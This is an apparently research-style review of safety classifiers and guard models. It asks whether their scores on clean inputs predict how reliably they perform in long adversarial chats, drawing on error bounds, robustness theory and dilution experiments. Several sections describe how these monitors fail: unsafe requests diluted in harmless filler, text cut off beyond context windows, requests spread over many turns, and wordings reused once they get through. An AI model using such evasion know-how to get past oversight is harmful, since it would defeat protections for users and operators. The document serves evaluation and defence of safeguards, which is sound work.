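# Safety classifiers in long adversarial conversations: does accuracy on clean inputs predict reliability?

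## What a clean score measures and what drift means

A safety classifier is a model, or a component of a model, that labels a message, a reply or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots run classifiers alongside the chat model because training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. When the classifier flags something, the software can block the request, withhold the answer or alert a person.

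Developers mostly test these classifiers on short inputs, each a single prompt or a prompt with its reply, labeled safe or unsafe. A classifier's clean score is its result on a standard test set of such inputs, where no attacker has adapted the inputs to the classifier. In use, the classifier processes dialogues that run for dozens of turns, and some users keep pushing after a refusal. Buyers, operators and regulators often have the clean score but need to know how the classifier performs in these long dialogues.

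### Inputs, outputs and the main types

In its simplest form, a classifier receives text and returns a number. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, and its *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes the output as a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check. The service takes no action. The developer picks a threshold, the score above which an input is flagged, and decides whether a flag leads to a block, a retry or human review. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a more automatic product, which answers a flagged input with a prepared message and replaces a flagged reply or masks part of it. A flag can also simply trigger a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges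 to one that uses more.

Most current classifiers belong to one of three types. One is the guard model, a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) for the labelling task. An example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it receives a list of hazard categories and a conversation, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another guard model, which the Qwen team at Alibaba trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples. It has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the setting. One variant labels a reply token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) while the chat model is still writing.

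A prompted language model does the same job without special training. It is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions along with the text and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* documents one such tool, which sends the conversation to an ordinary OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini by default, and gets back a yes or no with a confidence score. The tool checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to manipulate a chat model out of its safety rules.

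An activation probe takes as input the internal states of the chat model it monitors, rather than the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives the simplest version. For each token *j*, the chat model computes a long list of numbers, x_j. The probe multiplies each list by learned weights w, averages the results over all *n* tokens, and adds a constant, giving (1/n) Σ w·x_j plus the constant. A standard function then converts this to a score between 0 and 1. Because the chat model computes the x_j anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Other designs use the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens instead of the average, and this choice starts to matter when the text is long.

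### Where the classifier sits and how much it reads

An input classifier reads the user's message before the chat model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Meta writes in the Llama Guard 4 model card, hosted by NVIDIA, that input filtering catches unsafe content early, while output filtering gives the chat model a chance to answer a bad request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised refusals more. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the request, so Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in batches of tokens, using the conversation as context.

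The operator must also choose how much of a thirty-turn dialogue to give the classifier. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that checks only the latest user message, which saves money in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's tool passes along the last ten turns by default. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a classifier that keeps the most recent 24 turns and cuts each to 256 tokens. Small models have even tighter limits. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a 512-token window, and Meta advises developers to split longer text and scan the pieces in parallel. Every cut discards context that may determine the label. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which studies chat on the online gaming platform, groups messages into 50-line conversations because the same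 line can be innocent in one exchange and part of grooming in another.

The text a classifier reads can also differ from the text it judges. Suppose the assistant gave an unsafe answer in turn 3 and is discussing recipes by turn 10. *CompanionSafe* (2026) labels the entire dialogue unsafe if one assistant message is violating. *Safety Nudges* (2026) uses the history only as context and has the classifier flag problems only in the current exchange, so the right answer at turn 10 is "safe". Llama Guard 4 likewise receives the conversation and rates only its last message. The older Llama Guard 3, as released, scores individual messages, but *TRACE* (2026) gives it the full conversation and instructs it to treat an innocent-looking message as unsafe if the dialogue is steering toward harm.

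A message-level classifier judges one message or one exchange without the earlier turns. A conversation-level classifier judges the dialogue so far as a whole. Llama Guard 4, when used with history, falls between the two. An error rate on one of these tasks cannot be used as the error rate on another, even when the dialogues are identical.

### The metrics, through an invented example

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 95 of the unsafe ones and 27 of the 900 safe ones. Now suppose it has the same error rates on a service where only one message in 1,000 is unsafe.

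| Measure | Definition | 100 unsafe per 1,000 | 1 unsafe per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | share of unsafe messages flagged | 95% | 95% |
| Miss rate | one minus unsafe recall | 5% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | share of safe messages flagged | 3% | 3% |
| Accuracy | share of all messages labelled correctly | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are unsafe | 78% | 3% |
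| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The collapse in precision comes entirely from the mix of messages. On the new service, 100 out of 100,000 messages are unsafe, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 safe messages, which adds 2,997 false alarms, so only about one flagged message in 33 is unsafe. Accuracy rises slightly, but it is a poor guide here because a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

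F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts, which makes published rankings harder to interpret. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports typical clean scores. The firm ran classifiers over 7,232 single prompts from three public test sets, scored no assistant replies, and averaged the three F1 values. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, and says it conducted the analysis independently. About 7% of the prompts in one set, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 in another, XSTest, are unsafe. With its error rates unchanged, the invented classifier would score an F1 of about 0.81 on ToxicChat's mix and 0.96 on XSTest's.

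Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the operator of the invented classifier raises it until only 9 safe messages are flagged, recall might fall to 80%. F1 would fall only from 0.86 to 0.85, but the classifier would miss four times as many unsafe messages. The Qwen team's guard model has two such settings, a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. The largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat and 91.4 on the Aegis test set in strict mode, and 82.8 and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen report's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. An operator has to choose one mode before knowing the traffic, and either mode alone averages about 86, a point below the 87.0 that the same table lists for PolyGuard, a competing model.

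Developers also set thresholds by policy. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on safe cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Both teams accepted more misses to keep false alarms on ordinary users very low.

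AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe input scores above a random safe one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It does not show whether any usable threshold exists. OpenAI tested its jailbreak detector on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The default model had an AUROC of 0.928 but a recall of 0.000 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This can happen when more than 1% of the safe conversations share the highest score, because any threshold that flags an attack then flags those conversations too. The larger gpt-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.999 and caught every attack at that false-alarm rate. A clean score is therefore informative only together with its threshold, its mix of inputs and the unit the classifier was judging.

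### Drift, and three things that change together

Drift here means the change in a classifier's error rates as a conversation grows longer, while the classifier's weights stay the same. Engineers also use the word for changes in incoming data over months, which is a separate problem. Drift can raise the miss rate, the false-alarm rate or both. In the mild form, all scores slide downward together. Safe and unsafe inputs remain as separable as before, AUROC holds, and a new threshold for long conversations would correct the error rates. A new threshold can't correct the severe form, in which the scores of safe and unsafe inputs start to overlap.

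Errors that accumulate over a conversation can look like drift. If its errors are independent, a classifier that checks every message with a constant 3% false-alarm rate has about a 46% chance of flagging a harmless twenty-message conversation at least once. A study that reports errors per conversation will therefore show them rising with length, even though the error rate per message stays the same.

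As an adversarial conversation gets longer, at least three things change at once, and we cannot tell from a drop in recall alone which of them caused it.

The amount of text grows, which can mean both a longer input and dilution, where the unsafe share of the input shrinks. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separates these effects with two test sets. One surrounds an unsafe passage with increasing amounts of neutral text, which adds both length and dilution. The control set repeats the unsafe passage until it fills the same length, which adds length without dilution.

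The kind of content also changes. A single test prompt usually states what the user wants, but by turn 15 the request may be spread over several messages, refer back to an earlier answer, or appear in a discussion that began innocently. A classifier trained on self-contained prompts has seen few examples of such requests, even in short dialogues.

Finally, an adaptive attacker chooses each message after seeing how the system responded to the last one, so each refusal or block gives the attacker some information about where the boundary lies. Padding a prompt with harmless text or replaying a recorded dialogue does not reproduce this adaptation.

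Kramár and colleagues come close to testing the three separately. One group of inputs places a short request within up to a million tokens of code. A second contains synthetic dialogues that turn from harmless to malicious, along with matching dialogues that stay harmless. In the third, which they label adaptive red teaming, a language model rewrites each attack once, without feedback. They had tried a version with repeated feedback and found it not significantly better. The rewritten attacks are disguised and harder than the originals, but they are a fixed set, so they don't test a classifier against an opponent who reacts.

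Classifier drift also needs to be separated from changes in the chat model, which may refuse less often as a conversation goes on. Chen and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their work with earlier studies of how long inputs affect the safety of chat models. An attack succeeds only if the chat model complies and the classifier misses the result. Suppose the chat model complies with 10% of unsafe requests early in a dialogue and 40% later, while the classifier misses 5% throughout. If the two failures are independent, the attack success rate rises from 0.5% to 2% with no drift in the classifier. Conversely, if the chat model refuses nearly everything, the attack success rate stays low even when the classifier has stopped working. The two effects are harder to separate for activation probes, because any change in the chat model's internal states also changes what the probe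 reads. For guard models and prompted models, a study can separate them by scoring the classifier directly against labelled turns.

### Level, rank and bound

Whether a clean score predicts reliability in long adversarial conversations can be read as three different questions, and evidence on one may be of little use in answering the others.

The question of level is whether a classifier's clean score predicts its error rate later in a conversation. A classifier with 95% recall on single prompts might still have 95% at turn 20, or it might fall to 60%. The clean score can still predict later recall even if the two differ. If every classifier lost about 20 points, an operator could subtract 20 from the clean score to estimate later recall and plan the number of human reviewers accordingly.

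To choose between products, a buyer only needs to know whether the classifier with the better clean score is still the better one later in a conversation, even if both have deteriorated. The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from 1, when two scores put the systems in the same order, to −1, when the order is reversed. The correlation can be high even if every system in the comparison is unfit for use.

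The question of bound is whether the clean score, perhaps with some added assumptions, guarantees that the miss rate stays below a stated figure whatever the attacker does. Anyone certifying a classifier for high-stakes use would want such a guarantee, but it is the hardest answer to get from testing, because level and rank are averages over collected inputs and a bound must also hold for inputs that nobody has written yet.

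## Theory: when a score on ordinary inputs limits errors on hostile ones

A classifier's score on clean inputs sets an upper limit on its error rate on other inputs, and this limit can be calculated with simple arithmetic. For hostile dialogues, the limit is usually too high to be useful.

### The reweighting bound

Suppose the inputs in a test set follow one distribution, Q, and the inputs in use follow another, P. Give each input x a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more often x occurs in use than in the test. Let e(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If the classifier and the correct labels stay the same, then

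error in use = Σ P(x)·e(x) = Σ Q(x)·w(x)·e(x).

The error in use is the clean error with each mistake multiplied by its weight, so it is at most the largest weight times the clean error. The same bound holds for the miss rate if P and Q cover only unsafe inputs.

If a classifier has a clean error of 2% and no input is more than three times as common in use as in the test distribution, its error in use is at most 6%. If the largest such ratio, or weight, is 50, the bound is 100%, which every classifier satisfies. A weight of 50 is easy to reach. A kind of request has that weight if it makes up one in 1,000 test prompts and one in 20 messages in hostile dialogues. An input that never occurs in the test distribution, such as a twenty-turn dialogue when the test contains only single prompts, has an infinite weight, and then there is no bound.

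*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a more general version that can use an average weight instead of the largest one. In one case, the error in use is at most the square root of the product of the clean error and the average weight of the inputs met in use. With a clean error of 2% and an average weight of 5, the limit is 32%, even if a few inputs have a weight of 50.

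The error can come close to these limits. For any classifier, Mansour and colleagues construct a distribution that adds weight only to the inputs the classifier gets wrong and removes it from the rest. If the classifier gets 2% of clean inputs wrong and each of those becomes 50 times as likely, the new distribution consists entirely of mistakes. An ordinary change in traffic is unlikely to single out a classifier's errors this precisely, but an attacker searches for them and reuses the ones that work.

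An auditor can get a tighter limit by examining where a particular classifier makes errors. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) gives a procedure for estimating a model's worst average performance over all subgroups of a given size, and the size above which the model performs acceptably on every subgroup. Focusing on a subgroup that makes up 10% of the test population raises the weight of each example by a factor of at most 10, so the procedure applies the reweighting limit to one model's actual errors. The resulting certificate still covers only groups present in the test population.

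### Equal recall, unequal margins

The reweighting bound uses a single fact about the classifier, its clean error, but the scores behind that error contain more information. The margin of an unsafe input is the distance by which its score clears the threshold, and two classifiers with the same recall can have very different margins.

Suppose three hypothetical classifiers flag every input that scores above 0, and each one's scores on unsafe inputs follow a normal distribution. Suppose also that long conversations lower every score by 2.

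| Classifier | Mean score | Standard deviation | Clean recall | Recall after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| C | 2.5 | 1 | 99.4% | 69.1% |

A and B are indistinguishable on the clean test but end up 34 points apart. C has the best clean score, so a buyer would choose it, but it finishes 15 points behind B. Recall measures how many scores lie above the threshold but not how far above it they are, and that distance matters once the scores move.

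Raw margins can be misleading because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Halving all of B's scores would leave every decision unchanged and give B the same distribution as A. B does better in the example because a fall of 2 is one standard deviation of its scores but two standard deviations of A's. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the margins and the fall, in the same units. The evaluator can measure the margins with a clean test but needs long conversations to measure the fall.

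Dilution is one possible cause of such a fall. Consider a probe that averages its scores over all tokens and flags text when the average is above zero. Suppose tokens in an unsafe passage score +4 on average and harmless tokens score −1. If the unsafe passage makes up a share f of the text, the average is 5f − 1, so the probe stops flagging the text once f drops below 20%. A probe that scores the passage at +9 instead keeps flagging the text until f drops below 10%, although both probes flag the passage when it stands alone.

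Lowering the threshold by 2 restores the original error rates only if the safe scores have fallen too. But an attacker lowers only the scores of their own messages, so lowering the threshold to catch those messages causes more false alarms on everyone else's.

### Accuracy on the line

The reweighting bound describes the worst case. Classifiers often behave much more predictably under ordinary changes in the data, which is the best theoretical reason to trust a score on clean inputs.

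In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from a changed source, such as a rebuilt test set, later satellite photos or wildlife cameras in new places. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

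On that scale, the points often lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a rebuilt test set. For 162 satellite-image models, it accounted for 98.4%. The fit was looser for wildlife photos, at 88% for models pretrained on other images and 54% for models trained from scratch. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also found that clean and shifted accuracy were correlated, and attributed larger models' smaller accuracy losses to their higher clean accuracy.

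Accuracy still fell, often substantially, so anyone who took the clean score at face value would have expected too high an accuracy. But the models mostly kept their ranking, and a buyer who knew the line relating the two accuracies could have used it to estimate one from the other.

Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line appears in a simple mathematical model. Inputs from each of two classes form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the separation between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a displacement of fixed size in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit of the new accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of the old one, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in the paper's simulation, a clean accuracy of 97.7% becomes 91.9%, and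 84.1% becomes 75.8%.

The proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights, so it barely affects the score. An attacker who knows the weights can push directly against them, which has about √d times the effect of a typical random direction, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about 300 times in the paper's simulation, which has 100,000 dimensions. Miller and colleagues write that the relation between clean and shifted accuracy can be highly non-linear when an adversary picks the direction. Earlier attacks on images had shown that models with ordinary training usually have little or no robustness, however good their clean accuracy, while several other training methods produce a useful amount.

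A hostile chatbot user seldom knows the classifier's weights but learns from its reactions. This learning gradually removes the independence that the proof needs.

### Failures without an attacker

Some shifts break the relation between clean and shifted accuracy even though nobody designed them to. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, and those with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. When they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a linear fit to clean accuracy explained 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

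Models that do better on clean inputs can even do worse after the inputs shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report this pattern in several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In such cases, researchers who choose models by clean score will miss the ones that perform best after the shift.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify fitting wrong training labels as one cause of a negative relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the geographic region was a shortcut to the label, and they corrupted some of the labels. Among models that fitted the corrupted training labels perfectly, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. With correct labels, the relation was positive. It was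 also positive, but weaker, among models that had not fitted all the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early.

A theorem on linear classifiers shows that errors after a shift in the inputs become very likely when the classifier puts weight on many irrelevant features, the shift pushes against those weights, and the margins are small. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of label noise, it adds more wrong labels for the classifier to memorise.

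The same conditions could hold in safety data. Annotators disagree about borderline messages, and a classifier can learn to rely on tone, length or topic because they happened to go with the unsafe label in training. Sanyal and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, so this mechanism is plausible but still needs to be checked.

A strong overall correlation can also hide failures on subsets of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for coherent groups of examples and found some where accuracy on the line did not hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets show accuracy on the line because they leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful.

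Methods for forecasting accuracy after a shift have a similar weakness. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), they failed on data with strong shortcuts. On an image set that was split by category and had no strong shortcuts, the average rank correlation between forecast and actual accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category.

Similarly, a study that pools many kinds of hostile dialogue might find a strong correlation between clean and later performance, even if the classifier with the better clean score does worse against one kind of attack.

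### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The line suggests that improving the clean score improves everything else too. Work on adversarial attacks gives a reason to doubt this.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

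An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η (0.06 here) can reverse all the weak signals, so their average indicates the wrong class. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 makes no practical difference to it.

For this task, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has at most 19δ accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean inputs and under attack. Above 95%, every gain in clean accuracy lowers the upper bound on accuracy under attack.

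The factor of 19 is a weight of the same kind as in the reweighting bound. The strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of clean inputs and about 95% of inputs under attack, so these cases become 19 times as frequent. To exceed 95% accuracy on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of these cases, about a fifth of them to reach 96% and four fifths to reach 99%. Under attack, following the weak features in these cases gives the wrong answer.

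The researchers designed the task to have this property, so the theorem alone does not show that real tasks have it. In their image experiments, adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has altered) improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measures the loss in clean accuracy on a larger scale, comparing 186 adversarially trained image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The last column of the table includes only models for which he had the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

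| Image set and permitted change | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Clean gap, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

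The average gaps run from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary model of any design, but those figures also include differences in architecture and training data. Even the same-architecture gaps are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models, and fewer than half of the 186 have exact matches. All the figures for accuracy under attack come from one standard suite of attacks.

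Within the robust group, models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust. The ten most robust models in the first row average 93.7% on clean images, against 87.5% for all 98, and the other three rows show the same pattern. Better methods and larger models probably raised both clean accuracy and robustness over the years. So clean accuracy may predict which models are more robust within one training approach but not across approaches, because ordinary models have the best clean scores and little robustness.

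Accuracy under one attack may predict accuracy under other attacks better than accuracy on ordinary inputs does. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a benchmark, OODRobustBench, in which accuracy under attack fell sharply when the data or the type of attack changed. Accuracy after the change still had a strong linear correlation with the original accuracy under attack.

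### From images to dialogue

The reweighting bound and the margin example apply to dialogues without modification, because neither depends on what the inputs are. The trends and gaps measured on images transfer to dialogues less well.

In these studies, an attacker can make only small changes to an image. Changing a pixel by 8/255 of its range leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog. Someone in a conversation can add, delete or rephrase anything and spread a request over many turns, and there is no agreed measure of how large such a change is. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of permitted changes depends on the domain. A 14-point loss from resisting pixel changes therefore can't be converted into an estimate of the loss from resisting a determined user.

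Rewriting a message can also change its correct label. If a user removes the dangerous part of a request, the classifier should give it a lower score. The reweighting calculation assumes fixed labels, so researchers studying dialogues have to relabel the rewritten messages before counting errors.

The straight lines also depend on how the models were trained. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to models that learned from the same data, and some models that were trained differently lay on a different line. Guard models, prompted language models and activation probes are developed in very different ways, so there is little reason to expect them all to lie on one line.

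Evidence from text classification supports this caution. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan et al. compared models on five language tasks, including toxic text detection. Small fine-tuned models clearly beat large language models on familiar data when there was enough of it to train on. On unfamiliar data, language models given a few examples in the prompt did better. Those language models are now several generations old, but buyers of safety classifiers still have to choose between roughly the same types of model.

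Clean scores may also be less useful when all the candidates are good. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies 56 image models on a related task, recognising inputs that are unlike the training data. Among models up to the accuracy of a standard baseline (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to do better at this task, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above the baseline, the correlation was −0.08. A single correlation over all the models did not show this change. If the safety classifiers on a buyer's shortlist have nearly equal clean scores, the differences between those scores may likewise predict almost nothing else.

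Rephrased text is closer to dialogue than altered images are. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested language models on systematic paraphrases of standard benchmark questions. Scores dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed relatively stable. That is encouraging for a buyer who only needs the ranking, although paraphrasing is a mild change and these paraphrases weren't chosen to defeat a particular model.

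### False alarms over many turns

Even without drift, false alarms accumulate over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags each of n harmless messages with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a 1% rate over 20 messages, that is 18%.

An operator who wants to flag only 1% of harmless twenty-turn conversations therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per message, which requires a higher threshold and causes more misses. If safe and unsafe scores both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold has to rise by almost one standard deviation. A classifier that had 97.7% recall at the old threshold has about 85% at the new one. A clean score at the old threshold would overstate recall by nearly 13 points, even without any drift.

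Real errors are rarely independent, since the messages in one conversation share a user, a topic and a style. If the classifier raises a false alarm on every message in 1% of conversations and on none in the rest, the per-message rate is still 1%, but only 1% of conversations are flagged. If no conversation has more than one false alarm, 20% of conversations are flagged, which is the worst case and only slightly above the 18% expected if errors were independent.

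A more realistic example lies in between. Suppose 2% of harmless conversations are about a sensitive subject such as medication, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of the messages in them. It flags 0.2% of the messages in other harmless conversations, so the overall rate is again about 1%. Over 20 turns, it flags about 6% of harmless conversations at least once, a third of the share expected if errors were independent. But nearly everyone who discusses medication gets flagged, on average eight times. An operator who restricts accounts after several flags would mostly restrict those users.

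Correlation between misses makes a classifier less likely to catch a hostile dialogue. If the dialogue contains five unsafe messages and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one of them 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds a wording that gets through will probably keep using it, so one miss makes the next more likely. If the five outcomes are always the same, the chance of catching the dialogue falls to 50%. Testing on isolated messages can't distinguish these cases.

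## Experiments that lengthen the text without an attacker

The simplest way to test how length affects a safety classifier is to take a labelled message, surround it with harmless text and run the classifier again. The correct label stays the same and no attacker adapts to the classifier's decisions, so any change in its errors comes from the added text.

### Average results

In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on 13 guard models, scoring two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, for a total of 15 configurations. They collected about 15,200 labelled prompts and replies from 17 public test sets and inserted samples of these into passages from English Wikipedia. The combined text ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step. They put the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they first ran a group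 of guards over it and dropped every passage that any guard flagged.

The averages below are calculated from the results for each configuration. Safe recall is the share of safe samples that the guard labels safe.

| Words in the text | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean unsafe recall | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% |
| Mean safe recall | 86.7% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

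Unsafe recall fell by 50 points, and more than half of the loss had occurred by 4,096 words. Safe recall barely moved. Chen and colleagues give its average change as −1.3 points, but their own figures average +1.3. The loss of unsafe recall ranged from 15 to 86 points across configurations, so an operator can't forecast a guard's recall on long text by subtracting 50 points from its clean score.

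### Unreadable verdicts and moved thresholds

A guard model has to give its verdict in a fixed format that other software can read. At 32,768 words, four of the configurations produced unreadable outputs between 6.5% and 39.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues counted each unreadable output as a miss if the sample was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe.

Producing an unreadable output is a separate failure from calling an unsafe text safe. Software can detect an unreadable output and block the message, try again or alert a person, whereas a wrong "safe" verdict gives no warning. Long reasoning can also cause this failure. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as a guard and set it to reason at length. In about 20% of cases, it used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict.

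Unreadable outputs don't explain the main result in LongGuard. The other 11 configurations gave a readable verdict at least 99.7% of the time at the longest length, yet their unsafe recall also fell by 50 points on average. Their safe recall rose by about 8 points, which isn't visible in the average over all 15 configurations. For these guards, long harmless text made a "safe" verdict more likely whether or not the sample was safe.

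A push in one direction could be the mild form of drift, which a new threshold would correct. Results for the strict mode of Qwen3Guard-Gen, the Qwen team's guard, allow a rough check. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the guard's recall fell from 87.9% to 33.5% and its false-alarm rate from 15.3% to 4.8%. If safe and unsafe scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC fell from about 0.94 to about 0.81. Lowering the threshold until false alarms returned to 15.3% would raise recall to about 59%. On this estimate, a new threshold recovers roughly half of the lost recall, and the rest of the loss comes from safe and unsafe texts becoming harder to tell apart.

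### Dilution, length and the kind of filler

Chen and colleagues' control set fills the text with copies of the unsafe sample, which helps separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution.

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the unsafe sample | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

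The first row differs slightly from the averages above, but the drop is nearly the same. If the effects of length and dilution add up, length accounts for about 18 points of the loss and dilution for the other 33. This is good evidence that dilution matters more, but the split is approximate because repeating a sample changes more than the length of the text. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times in the longest text, and a guard that misses some copies may still react to others. The 18 points may therefore understate the effect of length.

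Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining fall comes from limits on how much text a guard can process and from token positions beyond those it met in training. Work outside safety makes the second explanation plausible. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts of a problem and the question, then masked those tokens so that the model could not read them. Only the distance between the facts and the question still differed from the short version. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a standard set of exam questions still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 53.8% to 42.0%. Several guards in LongGuard come from these two model families, although labelling a text as unsafe is a different task from answering exam questions.

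Some classifiers never receive all of a long text, so they cannot detect an unsafe passage in the missing part, however obvious it is. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares 14 detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a document to take control of the AI system reading it. Ten of the 14 ran with everything beyond their context window cut off, and for seven of those the window was 512 tokens.

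Dilution also affects prompted language models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. When they held the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. The models still flagged about the right number of sentences, so they seem to have judged how much harmful text there was better than where it was. When the models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many, but on the toxicity data they caught 94% to 98% of the harmful ones. A reader who saw only that recall would not have expected the misses in the long lists.

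The unsafe share of the text doesn't explain everything, however. She et al. added Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the documents. Adding five documents changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single document produced most of the changes, and further ones added few. If the unsafe share were the main cause, ten documents should have changed many more verdicts than one.

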